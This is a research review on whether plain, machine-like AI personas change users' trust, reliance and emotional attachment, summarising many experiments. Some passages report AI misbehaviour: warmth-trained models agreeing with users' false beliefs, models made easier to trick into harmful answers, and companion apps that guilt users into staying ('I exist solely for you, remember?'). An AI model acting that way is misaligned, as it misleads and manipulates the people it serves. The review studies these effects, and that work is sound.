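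Besides loneliness, a person's attachment style, or habits of closeness, could also matter. Securely attached people find it fairly easy to depend on others, anxiously attached people crave closeness and fear rejection, and avoidant people prefer to keep their distance. For *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven undergraduates who used ChatGPT often and were in romantic relationships. The secure students described ChatGPT as a tool for sorting out their thoughts before or alongside talking to people. The avoidant students used it so they wouldn't have to show weakness to a partner, and one called it a possible "crutch".

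Seven interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The students also chose their own attachment style from a description, and none chose the anxious one, which seems the most likely to go with wanting promises of loyalty. The students said they valued ChatGPT because it answered at once, didn't judge them and couldn't be hurt by anything they said. One avoidant student liked not having to worry about the AI's feelings. A machine-like persona would keep all of these advantages. Some people who confide in chatbots may therefore have little use for a human-like mode, even if they have few people to confide in.

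People may also misjudge what they use a chatbot for. Lin and Hou cite a study in which 92.9% of users treated a chatbot as a companion at some point in their conversation logs, while only 11.8% said they used it for companionship. A survey that asked people whether they wanted a companion would miss most of those users, and a human-like mode might miss them too if its label suggested it was for lonely people.

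### The same person can want both

Whether people want a human-like assistant may depend on the task as well as on who they are. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 adults used a chatbot with eight sliders that controlled traits such as how lively or deferential it was. They talked to it about a stressful deadline, a strange nightmare and a difficult team project, and could adjust one slider at each turn. They wanted an engaged, decent and useful chatbot for all three tasks, but their other preferences changed with the task, and some kept adjusting the sliders as the conversation went on.

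OpenAI has come to a similar view from its own user research. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo writes that some users want very direct, neutral replies and others want empathy, but most want both from one assistant at different times, with more sympathy about health or relationships and more directness about search and copywriting. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since an assistant that adapts on its own gives users less reason to switch to another, but the slider experiment's results are consistent with it.

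This is a problem for a simple switch between a machine-like default and a human-like mode. A user who turned on the human-like mode one night to talk about a divorce might still have it on the next morning while checking a tax form, when a warm tone would help little and unearned trust could lose them money. Elgan's button, which resets at every use, would avoid this, but users would have to press it for each personal conversation.

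Participants enjoyed controlling the sliders, but they also reported seeing the adjustable chatbot as more human-like and trusting it more, which a regulator would probably not want. The experiment was exploratory, and its sliders were much more elaborate than a single button. But if choosing a persona makes it seem more like a person, users who opt in to a human-like assistant could become more attached to it than users who are given one by default.

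## Does a less human-like assistant change trust and reliance on its answers?

A machine-like default protects users only if it changes what they believe or do, even if most of them keep it. Critics of human-like assistants expect such a default to reduce over-reliance in particular. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), an overview of that problem, treats chatbots' human-like language as the most fundamental way they encourage over-reliance.

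Recent experiments only partly support this view. Human-like cues sometimes slightly raise the trust people report and sometimes slightly lower it, and most trials that recorded behaviour found no effect on it. The clearest harm occurs when a developer trains a model to be warm and its answers become less accurate.

### Why less reliance can mean worse decisions

Over-reliance is the share of an assistant's wrong answers that a user accepts, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the user rejects. Changing the persona can reduce one and increase the other.

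Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When a user rejects an answer, she works the question out alone and is right half the time. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Warm persona | Plain persona |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 74 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 16 | 12 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 7.5% | 15% |
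| Answers rejected | 10 | 20 |
| Correct outcomes | 74 + 5 = 79 | 68 + 10 = 78 |

The plain persona cuts the user's over-reliance by 20 percentage points but leaves her with one fewer correct outcome overall. It makes her more doubtful of every answer without making her better at spotting mistakes. She rejects four more wrong answers, which gains her two correct outcomes, but she also rejects six more right answers, which loses her three.

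The result depends on how accurate she is without the assistant. If she were right 80% of the time alone, she would gain 3.2 correct outcomes by rejecting the four extra wrong answers and lose only 1.2 by rejecting the six right ones. It also depends on the stakes, because one wrong drug dose may matter more than several wasted checks. As assistants become more accurate, there are fewer wrong answers to catch, so general suspicion does more harm. A trial that shows only that people agreed less with a plain assistant therefore doesn't show that they were better off.

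### What people say about trust

Questionnaires suggest that competence affects trust in a chatbot far more than warmth does. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, had 115 people, mostly students, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the chatbot seemed, with three levels of each. Trust rose by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale from the least to the most competent version, and by 0.6 from the least to the most warm.

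Almost all of the gain in trust from warmth (0.54 points) came between the lowest and middle levels. A default assistant might therefore lose about half a point of trust if it dropped all friendliness, but very little if it kept ordinary courtesy.

For the other participants, Kadambi and colleagues varied two kinds of empathy. People trusted the assistant about half a point more when it showed that it understood the user's state of mind. When it seemed to share the user's feelings, they found it about half a point more human-like but didn't trust it more. So removing claims of emotion, as ARI wants for minors, may make an assistant seem less human without changing how much people trust it.

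These gaps are probably larger than they would be between two real products. The researchers told the least competent version to perform badly, which no company would do. Each participant also tried every combination, which made the differences easy to notice.

Agreement also affects trust, and it often accompanies a human-like style. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes an experiment that separates their effects. People considered an AI's response to a hypothetical conflict with someone else. When the AI took their side, their trust in its ability rose by 0.46 points and their trust in its character by 0.59. A human-like style raised trust in its character by 0.39 points, but the 0.15-point rise in trust in its ability could easily have been chance. Only agreement made people surer that they had been right and less willing to repair the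 relationship. A less human-like assistant could still do most of this harm if it took the user's side.

Surveys tend to show a much stronger link between human-likeness and trust than experiments do. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, found both patterns in the same 1,256 people, each of whom asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a friendly or machine-like writing style. None of these cues significantly changed trust, alone or in combination. Yet people who saw the adviser as more human-like trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust (1 is a perfect correlation).

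Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues work indirectly, by making the adviser seem more human, which then raises trust. Another explanation is that people who already like chatbots give them high marks for everything. Even if the first explanation is entirely right, the effect of the cues would be small:

- The friendly writing style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.18 standard deviations.
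- Multiplying 0.18 by the correlation of 0.59 gives an expected rise in emotional trust of about 0.10 standard deviations, or 0.12 points.
- For trust in the adviser's competence, the same calculation gives 0.07 standard deviations, or 0.06 points.

Writing style affected perceived human-likeness more than the photo did, and the name had almost no effect. A regulator who wanted assistants to seem less human would achieve more by changing their writing style than by banning names like David.

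Participants who knew little about finance may be more easily swayed by a human-like adviser. Participants who saw the adviser as more human-like tended to trust its competence more, and those who trusted its competence more tended to see its advice as less risky. This indirect link was about 50% stronger among novices than among people who said they knew a lot about finance. However, the evidence is correlational, and nobody in the study invested any money.

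### What people do

People can say they trust an assistant and still ignore its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed what they did when their choices affected their pay.

The largest trial to measure behaviour, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), found no overall effect of human-likeness on trust. It recruited 400 people in each of six countries (Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States) to chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a local first name, a human emoji, informal wording, uneven reply times, a warm tone and many follow-up questions. The least human-like had a robot emoji and a steady, factual style.

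Participants then played a trust game for real rewards, deciding how many of 100 points to hand over to the chatbot. They entrusted practically the same amount to both versions (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. The human-like version made people write more (d = 0.25). They rated it 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, but no higher for competence or intelligence, which may be why they trusted it no more.

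A trust game measures whether people expect a partner to treat them well. Someone might hand over 50 points after a chat about noodles and still check everything the chatbot says about a tax deadline, or hand over few points and accept the deadline unchecked. The conversations were short, written and harmless, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to medical advice or a personal crisis.

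Responses also differed between countries, which the overall result does not show. Brazilians who used a more human-like chatbot said they trusted it more and were keener to use AI again. Japanese participants said they trusted the chatbot less when it had a human-like presentation but a factual manner. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, a rule written for American users could have the opposite effect in Japan.

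An earlier part of the project suggests that a machine-like default may not remove the cues people notice most. The researchers instructed the chatbot not to claim any human characteristics, such as a body or emotions, yet 68% of 1,100 people in ten countries rated it as somewhat or completely human-like. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 23% mentioned the speed of the replies, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. ARI's four components would not change the flow or the speed.

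Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with spoken advice. *What's the Difference?* asked 81 people to diagnose patients from short descriptions of their symptoms. After each choice, participants heard an AI recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers had written every recommendation in advance, half to confirm the participant's choice and half to contradict it. The study compared two voices reading the same explanations. One was expressive, with audible breaths and the German equivalent of "um", and the other was flat and low-pitched.

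Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The voice made no significant difference. The published model implies switching rates after a contradiction of about 45% for the human-like voice and 42% for the machine-like one. Participants heard only 162 contradictions in each voice, so the study could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

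Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, though no more competent. But they followed it only about as often as the other voice. None of the diagnoses counted as correct, so the experiment shows how readily people defer to an AI, but not whether they over-rely on it.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used questions with known answers in an online experiment with 348 people. Participants predicted from a profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime or would want a second date. They then read advice from AI advisers that were right 70% of the time, and decided again. Presenting a panel of three advisers in a more human-like way made the advice seem more useful in some tasks, but on average it didn't make people conform more or perform worse. Agreement among the advisers mattered more. People over-relied on the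 advisers when they were nearly unanimous, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

### A warm chatbot that is wrong half the time

One trial did find that warmth increased over-reliance. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot showed each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could question it further or search the web, and a browser extension recorded which sites they opened.

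Half of the participants got a neutral chatbot and the other half got a warm one. The researchers made the warm answers by adding emojis to the neutral ones, along with "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end. The facts were the same, so any difference in acceptance came from the style.

People with the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of accepting its wrong answers as people with the neutral one (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.9 times, p = 0.030). For a user with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, the estimated increase would raise that chance to about 58%, with a range of 42% to 72%.

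The estimated effect of warmth was almost the same for right answers (1.9 times the odds, p = 0.057) as for wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect for wrong answers was significant, and suggest that warmth sways people when conflicting information leaves them uncertain. But the two results fell just on either side of the usual significance threshold, which isn't evidence that the effects differ. Warmth may simply make people more agreeable, whether the answer is right or wrong.

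If so, it would increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance, much as in the invented example. The trial's other results fit this. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the estimate slightly favoured the warm chatbot. In everyday use, assistants are right far more than half the time, so a general increase in agreement could help people more often than it hurt them, although the mistakes they accepted might be serious.

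Warmth did not change how often people checked answers, either. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Checking was much more closely related to people's general trust in chatbots than to warmth. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher also had about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer, roughly the same effect as the warm style. Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the task, so using the chatbot may have influenced it.

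The trial is probably weaker evidence about a machine-like default than its design suggests. Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7, so the trial compared an ordinary assistant with an effusive one. A really plain assistant might have reduced over-reliance further, or it might have made no difference beyond that of removing the emojis. Having to install tracking software also drove many people away, and those who stayed may have been less cautious than average.

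### When warmth changes the answers

Yazan and colleagues kept the facts constant by writing the answers in advance. In a real product, the same model produces both the tone and the facts, and training that changes one can change the other.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations warmer in style while keeping the content, then trained each model on the rewritten replies. They tested the trained models on general knowledge, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

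The warm models made more mistakes than the originals. The gap widened when the user expressed sadness or a mistaken belief, but narrowed when the user admired or deferred to the model:

| What the user's message added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for, or deference to, the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
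| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who felt down suggested the Earth was flat. The original model gently corrected the claim, while the warm one sympathised and agreed. Yet nearly all the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from three percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training process itself is unlikely to have caused the warm models' extra mistakes. The result also shows that a developer can make a model plainer without making it less accurate. But the cold versions of GPT-4o and Qwen were only about as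 accurate as the originals, so a company with an ordinary assistant may gain little accuracy by removing warmth, even if it would lose some by adding more.

In the invented example, this drop in accuracy matters more than the change in reliance. Suppose the warm persona lowers the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 73%, and the user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before (92.5% and 80%). She would accept about 67.5 right answers and 21.6 wrong ones, and would get about half of the remaining 11 questions right by herself. Her total would be about 73 correct outcomes instead of 79. When the assistant's accuracy stayed the same, switching from the warm persona to the plain one changed her total by only one.

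Under an opt-in rule, people who switched on a human-like mode could therefore get friendlier but less accurate answers. The increase in errors would be largest for those who told the assistant they were sad. The loss of accuracy would also depend on how a company built the mode. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of training the model to be warm, the loss was usually smaller and less consistent, though it still reached 14 points for one model when users stated wrong beliefs.

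The findings do not show that every human-like cue makes a model less accurate. The rewriting added sympathy, informal language, words like "we" and reassurance that the user's view made sense. The reassurance seems the most likely cause, because a model that learns to validate feelings may also validate beliefs. The experiment provides no evidence that the word "I" does harm. The models also date from 2024, and developers may now be better at training an assistant to be both warm and honest.

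Cheung and Yang (2026) offer some evidence in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that better training data would help. They found that warmth training made models easier to trick into harmful answers, a problem that Ibrahim and colleagues had not found on their own test of refusals. Cheung and Yang reduced the problem across four models by training on conversations in which a disagreeable user gets a warm, calming reply, so that the model sees warmth without easy agreement. If this approach also protects factual accuracy, the extra errors would be a fault in how companies build warm personas, and an opt-in rule would be a roundabout way to fix it.

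People may like a more accurate persona less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini several personas, including an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective persona was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model with no special prompt. Yet people who used the objective persona trusted it less and found it less respectful and less satisfying.

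Participants' behaviour changed much less. In a study of 200 people discussing policy questions, the chatbot's persona had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions, though the objective persona was more likely to leave them less confident. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using the chatbot's feedback, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between personas. Each persona was tested on only about 50 people, so moderate effects could have gone undetected.

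This experiment was about agreement, not human-likeness, and the objective persona could say "I". But it shows why a regulator should not judge a default by trust ratings. Trust could fall because users had become properly cautious, or because they disliked a better assistant.

### Could a plain tone make people trust an assistant more?

A machine-like persona might make over-reliance worse. Reani and colleagues point out that in fields such as finance, a machine-like style can look more professional than a chatty one, and so more competent. A user might take "The recommended contribution is 8%" more seriously than "I'd go for 8%!", even though the same model wrote both.

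Some evidence suggests that people are slightly more willing to rely on a less human-like assistant. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used a language model to write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot behaved like a companion, for example by validating the user, describing its emotions or using terms of endearment. People who read the companion-like conversations were slightly less willing to rely on the chatbot for information than people who read ordinary ones. The drop was 0.13 points among 628 Americans and 0.04 points among 3,646 people in four countries. Claims of a relationship with the user, such as calling the user "my darling", reduced this willingness most consistently.

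Readers in the American study also trusted a chatbot less when it pointed out that it was an AI. A default that followed ARI's plan would remove the endearments and add these reminders, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. But the readers were judging someone else's conversation, and a person addressed as "my darling" may find comfort in words that seem absurd to a stranger reading the transcript.

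Other trials provide little evidence that a plain tone raises trust. The machine-like financial adviser had no significant advantage, and participants in the diagnosis study thought the flat voice was less trustworthy and no more competent. If a plain tone makes an assistant seem more authoritative, the average effect is probably small.

The label is the first of two features of the proposals that could make it larger. Elgan's plan would require companies to present the chatbot as a neutral tool, and users might take that as a promise of accuracy. None of these trials tested such a label.

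The second is how the assistant expresses doubt. Deleting a human-sounding hedge turns "Maybe it's Lusaka" into "Lusaka", which sounds certain. The user loses a useful warning and may accept an answer that she would otherwise have checked. A well-written default would express the doubt without sounding human, as in "Possibly Lusaka. This needs checking."

### Which cues matter, and by how much?

The table sets out the main estimates. They use different scales, so they show which outcomes changed more clearly than which cue was strongest.

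| Cue | Outcome | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, lowest to highest level | Stated trust (1–7) | +0.6 | Kadambi and colleagues |
| Appearing to share the user's feelings | Stated trust (1–7) | None detected | Kadambi and colleagues |
| Photo, name and writing style | Stated trust | None detected | Reani and colleagues |
| Human-like presentation and sociability | Points entrusted in a game | None (d = 0.002) | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues |
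| Human-like voice | Switching diagnosis when contradicted | About 45% against 42%, not significant | Röthlingshöfer and colleagues |
| Effusive wording and emojis | Accepting wrong answers | About twice the odds (1.1 to 3.9) | Yazan and colleagues |
| Training a model to be warm | Wrong answers given | +7.4 points, or +11.9 with a sad user | Ibrahim and colleagues |

The table omits the word "I", which many of the proposals would restrict, because none of these trials varied it alone. *Dehumanizing Machines* mentions a 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which "I" raised trust in some contexts but not others. This is weak evidence for a rule that would affect almost every sentence an assistant writes.

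A default that removed names, photos and claims of emotion but stayed polite would probably have little effect on how people use an assistant's answers. Removing effusive praise looks more promising, but the only evidence is one trial with a wide margin of error. The largest and most consistent effect in the table is on what the model says, so requiring companies to test each persona for accuracy, including with sad or mistaken users, might prevent more wrong decisions than regulating tone.

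These estimates also come from conversations that mostly lasted a few minutes. Someone who has asked the same assistant for advice every day for a year has had time to learn where it goes wrong, or to stop checking. A better trial would give people either an ordinary assistant or a plain one for several months, include some answers known to be wrong, and record which of those people accepted. If each person saw only one wrong answer, and people accepted 40% of them from the ordinary assistant and 35% from the plain one, the trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

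## Does a less human-like assistant reduce emotional attachment?

A less human-like assistant seems to reduce attachment modestly. In the largest experiment so far, people who talked to a plain version of an AI model for four weeks felt less sad when the conversations ended than people who talked to a warmer version, and were less inclined to see the model as a friend. The two groups did not differ in mental health or social life. Two smaller trials also found no overall effect on wellbeing, though neither compared a warm persona with a really plain one.

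### Five versions of one model

The large experiment comes from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, describe two randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults in all. They used steering to vary how human-like Llama 3.1 70B was. In the model's activations, they found a direction v that corresponds to what they call relationship-seeking. This includes human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience, and attempts to build a relationship, such as gradually disclosing more. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations h at one layer:

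h ← h + λv

The multiplier λ controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At +1 the model is at its warmest and most sociable, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is cold and formal and avoids any relationship. The trials set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. In a preliminary test, 297 people found the replies steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and about equally coherent.

In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 people to the five settings and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated UK policy. In the other trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Comparing the two trials shows which effects appear only with repeated contact, though people were not randomly assigned between them.

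Participants could not easily change the model's persona by asking. Kirk and colleagues tested this in simulated conversations with requests such as "talk to me like we're close friends". These requests shifted the model's style by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale when the persona came from a written prompt, but by less than 0.25 points when it came from strong steering. The trial's results therefore apply to a locked default, and a default that users could override by asking would probably have a smaller effect.

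### What changed after four weeks

The main results compare the average of the two positive settings with the average of the two negative ones. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected to and understood by the AI | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
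| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool | +14.48 |
| Rating the AI as helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |

The persona had its largest effect on how people saw the AI and a much smaller effect on what they did with it. Even the reliance score partly measures feelings, because it combines a question about using the AI's information or advice with one about wishing to talk to it between sessions. It is therefore weak evidence of whether people accepted wrong answers.

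Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and average scores for sadness, understanding and reliance were between 42 and 50, at or just below the neutral midpoint. So the typical participant was not distressed at losing the AI, and the warmer persona mostly made people disagree less firmly with these statements. On average, participants also still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend.

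Some of the effect may come from the model agreeing with users rather than from its warmth. Kirk and colleagues found that the model's score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. People tend to trust an AI more when it takes their side, so they may also grow fonder of it. A developer who removed the human-like cues but left the sycophancy might see a smaller fall in attachment than the trial suggests.

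### Attachment peaks close to today's assistants

Attachment did not rise steadily with human-likeness. It was highest at around +0.5 and lower at +1, where the model's emotional displays and claims of personal experience may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues described the pattern with a dose-response curve, which shows how an outcome changes as the dose increases:

attachment = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

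In their results, b₁ is positive and b₂ and b₃ are negative, so the curve rises and then falls. The values below are invented to illustrate this. They use b₁ = 6, b₂ = −3 and b₃ = −4, and set attachment to the unsteered model at zero.

| Setting (λ) | Attachment compared with the unsteered model |
|---|---|
| −1 | −5.0 |
| −0.5 | −3.3 |
| 0 | 0 |
| +0.28 | +1.4 |
| +0.5 | +1.8 |
| +1 | −1.0 |

The table includes +0.28 because Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about that human-like. They had another AI model score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The estimate may be too low for longer chats, because they scored one reply to each prompt and many human-like behaviours appear only later in a conversation. Newer assistants may also be more or less human-like than this.

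On the invented curve, toning an assistant down from +0.28 to 0 would reduce attachment by only 1.4 points, and toning it down to −0.5 would reduce attachment by 4.6 points. Making the assistant much more effusive, at +1, would also reduce attachment, by 2.4 points. A rule that only forbade companies to make assistants more human-like could therefore leave them close to the point of greatest attachment, and a slightly less effusive default might barely reduce attachment.

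The +6.04 difference in sadness averages over the +0.5 and +1 settings, and no trial participant used +0.28, so it doesn't exactly measure the effect of replacing today's assistants with plain ones. The exact peak is also uncertain, because the researchers tested only five settings.

### What "one in 23" counts

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while enjoying it less, a pattern that appears in much more severe form in addiction. They estimated whether each participant's liking (how engaging and likeable the AI seemed) and wanting (sadness when the week's conversations ended) rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% liked it less but wanted it more, which the researchers call a dependency profile.

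This profile was more common among people with a relationship-seeking model. The researchers express the difference as a number needed to harm, a figure from medicine:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

The number needed to harm was 23, which means a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a relationship-seeking model had the profile, compared with 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding one. In a group of 23 people, about six would have the profile with the relationship-seeking model and about five with the other. The number needed to harm fell to 11 in a comparison between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model and people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

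The profile depends only on the direction of two trends, so it isn't a diagnosis and can include someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. The definition favours the plain models because people came to like them more over the month, and someone who grew sadder about losing a model but also enjoyed it more would count as healthy. The "one in 23" figure may therefore partly reflect growing enjoyment of the plain models rather than less sadness about losing them.

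### The plain model grew on people

That growing enjoyment favors a machine-like default. In the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because ratings fell for the relationship-seeking models (by 0.17 points per session) and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones (by 0.19). Helpfulness ratings for the two types were similar throughout.

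A company that tested both personas for a day would therefore overestimate how much its users would miss the warm one. Users could make the same mistake if they tried a plain assistant on Monday and switched to human-like mode on Tuesday, because they would have judged the plain assistant when it was least appealing. But the participants could not switch, and the researchers paid them to keep talking. If the plain persona were a real default, the people who disliked it most might leave before they had time to warm to it.

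Using a warm model also made people want AI companionship more. After four weeks, people with relationship-seeking models rated their likelihood of seeking companionship from AI in future 5.83 points higher than people with relationship-avoiding models, after adjusting for their initial ratings. In the other trial, a single session made no significant difference a month later. The four-week result supports the idea that new users who start with a plain assistant may never develop much desire for a warm one. It also means that today's demand for human-like AI comes partly from the assistants people have already used, so a company can't treat it as a fixed preference.

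Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a similar effect after a much shorter exposure. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI in future, whether or not they had initially wanted one. The researchers asked right after the conversation. Kirk and colleagues found no effect from a single chat, possibly because they waited a month to ask.

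In Shi and colleagues' study, only the people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. If the same is true of personas, people who opt in to a human-like mode might be better served by it than people who get a warm persona by default. But participants in the study chose between a human and an AI rather than between two styles of AI.

### The topic mattered more than the persona for reliance

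People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, a difference about three times as large as the persona's effect. The reliance gap grew from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth, and the gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts grew from 4.15 to 9.26 points.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the reliance score includes acting on advice, and a conversation about a difficult marriage is more likely than a debate about rail ownership to produce advice that someone can act on that week. Persona also had a larger effect than topic on how understood people felt (10.34 points against 3.52). Still, a machine-like default wouldn't stop people from discussing their marriages every evening, and the growing gap suggests that some would come to rely on the assistant.

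Companies might also restrict memory, since an assistant that remembers a user's problems could seem more like a friend. Kirk and colleagues gave half the participants a model that remembered earlier conversations. Memory made people see the model as slightly more like a friend, by 2.98 points, but had little effect on most other outcomes. Even without memory, the warm models seemed to remember more than the plain ones did.

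### Saying goodbye to a cold model

Questionnaires can pick up feelings that people wouldn't act on, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% did it. People who had talked to the AI for a month had twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had talked to it once.

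Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking models, but they were also fairly common with the coldest models, so the overall difference between warm and plain models was not significant. This is the weakest part of the case that a plain persona reduces attachment, because goodbyes were the only measure that required people to give something up.

Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings. The overall rate suggests that about 160 people in that group said goodbye, so the 15.8% is only about 25 people, but the difference is still large. Someone who has confided in an assistant for a month may well feel rebuffed by a curt reply to their goodbye.

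The problem did not appear at −0.5, which was also a plain setting. A default could probably avoid it by staying polite. For instance, it could answer a goodbye with "Goodbye, and good luck with the interviews" without saying it will miss the user. None of the proposals requires an assistant as cold as the one at −1, and ARI's components would permit this goodbye.

### Which cues create the bond?

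Steering changed many cues together, so the trial can't show whether jokes, claimed feelings or the word "I" mattered most. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) used survey answers to sort 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as an object to those with an intimate bond. Some participants felt deep companionship without attributing a mind to the AI, so an assistant's denial that it has a mind may not be enough to prevent attachment. About three-quarters of participants named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion, so such bonds are not limited to specialised apps.

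Some other cues look like more promising targets. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, with messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, such messages kept people talking longer. De Freitas argues that they work by making the AI seem needy, so that the user feels responsible for it as well as comforted by it. ARI's ban on expressed emotions and promises of loyalty would remove these messages, but so would a much narrower rule that allowed an assistant to be friendly and only banned making users feel guilty for leaving.

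De Freitas also cites surveys in which users of Replika, a companion app, felt closer to it than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. The companion persona may strengthen attachment, but people who download a companion app probably want a bond to begin with, so the surveys can't show how much of the difference comes from the persona. Kirk and colleagues' random assignment helps address this problem.

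### Why two other trials found no effect

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. It asked 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but this could be because people who were already struggling used it more.

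The other trial compared an AI companion with no AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people with no particular wish for an AI companion to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a very human-like companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had had on their relationships. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group had kept using it, while 62% of the word game group had kept playing.

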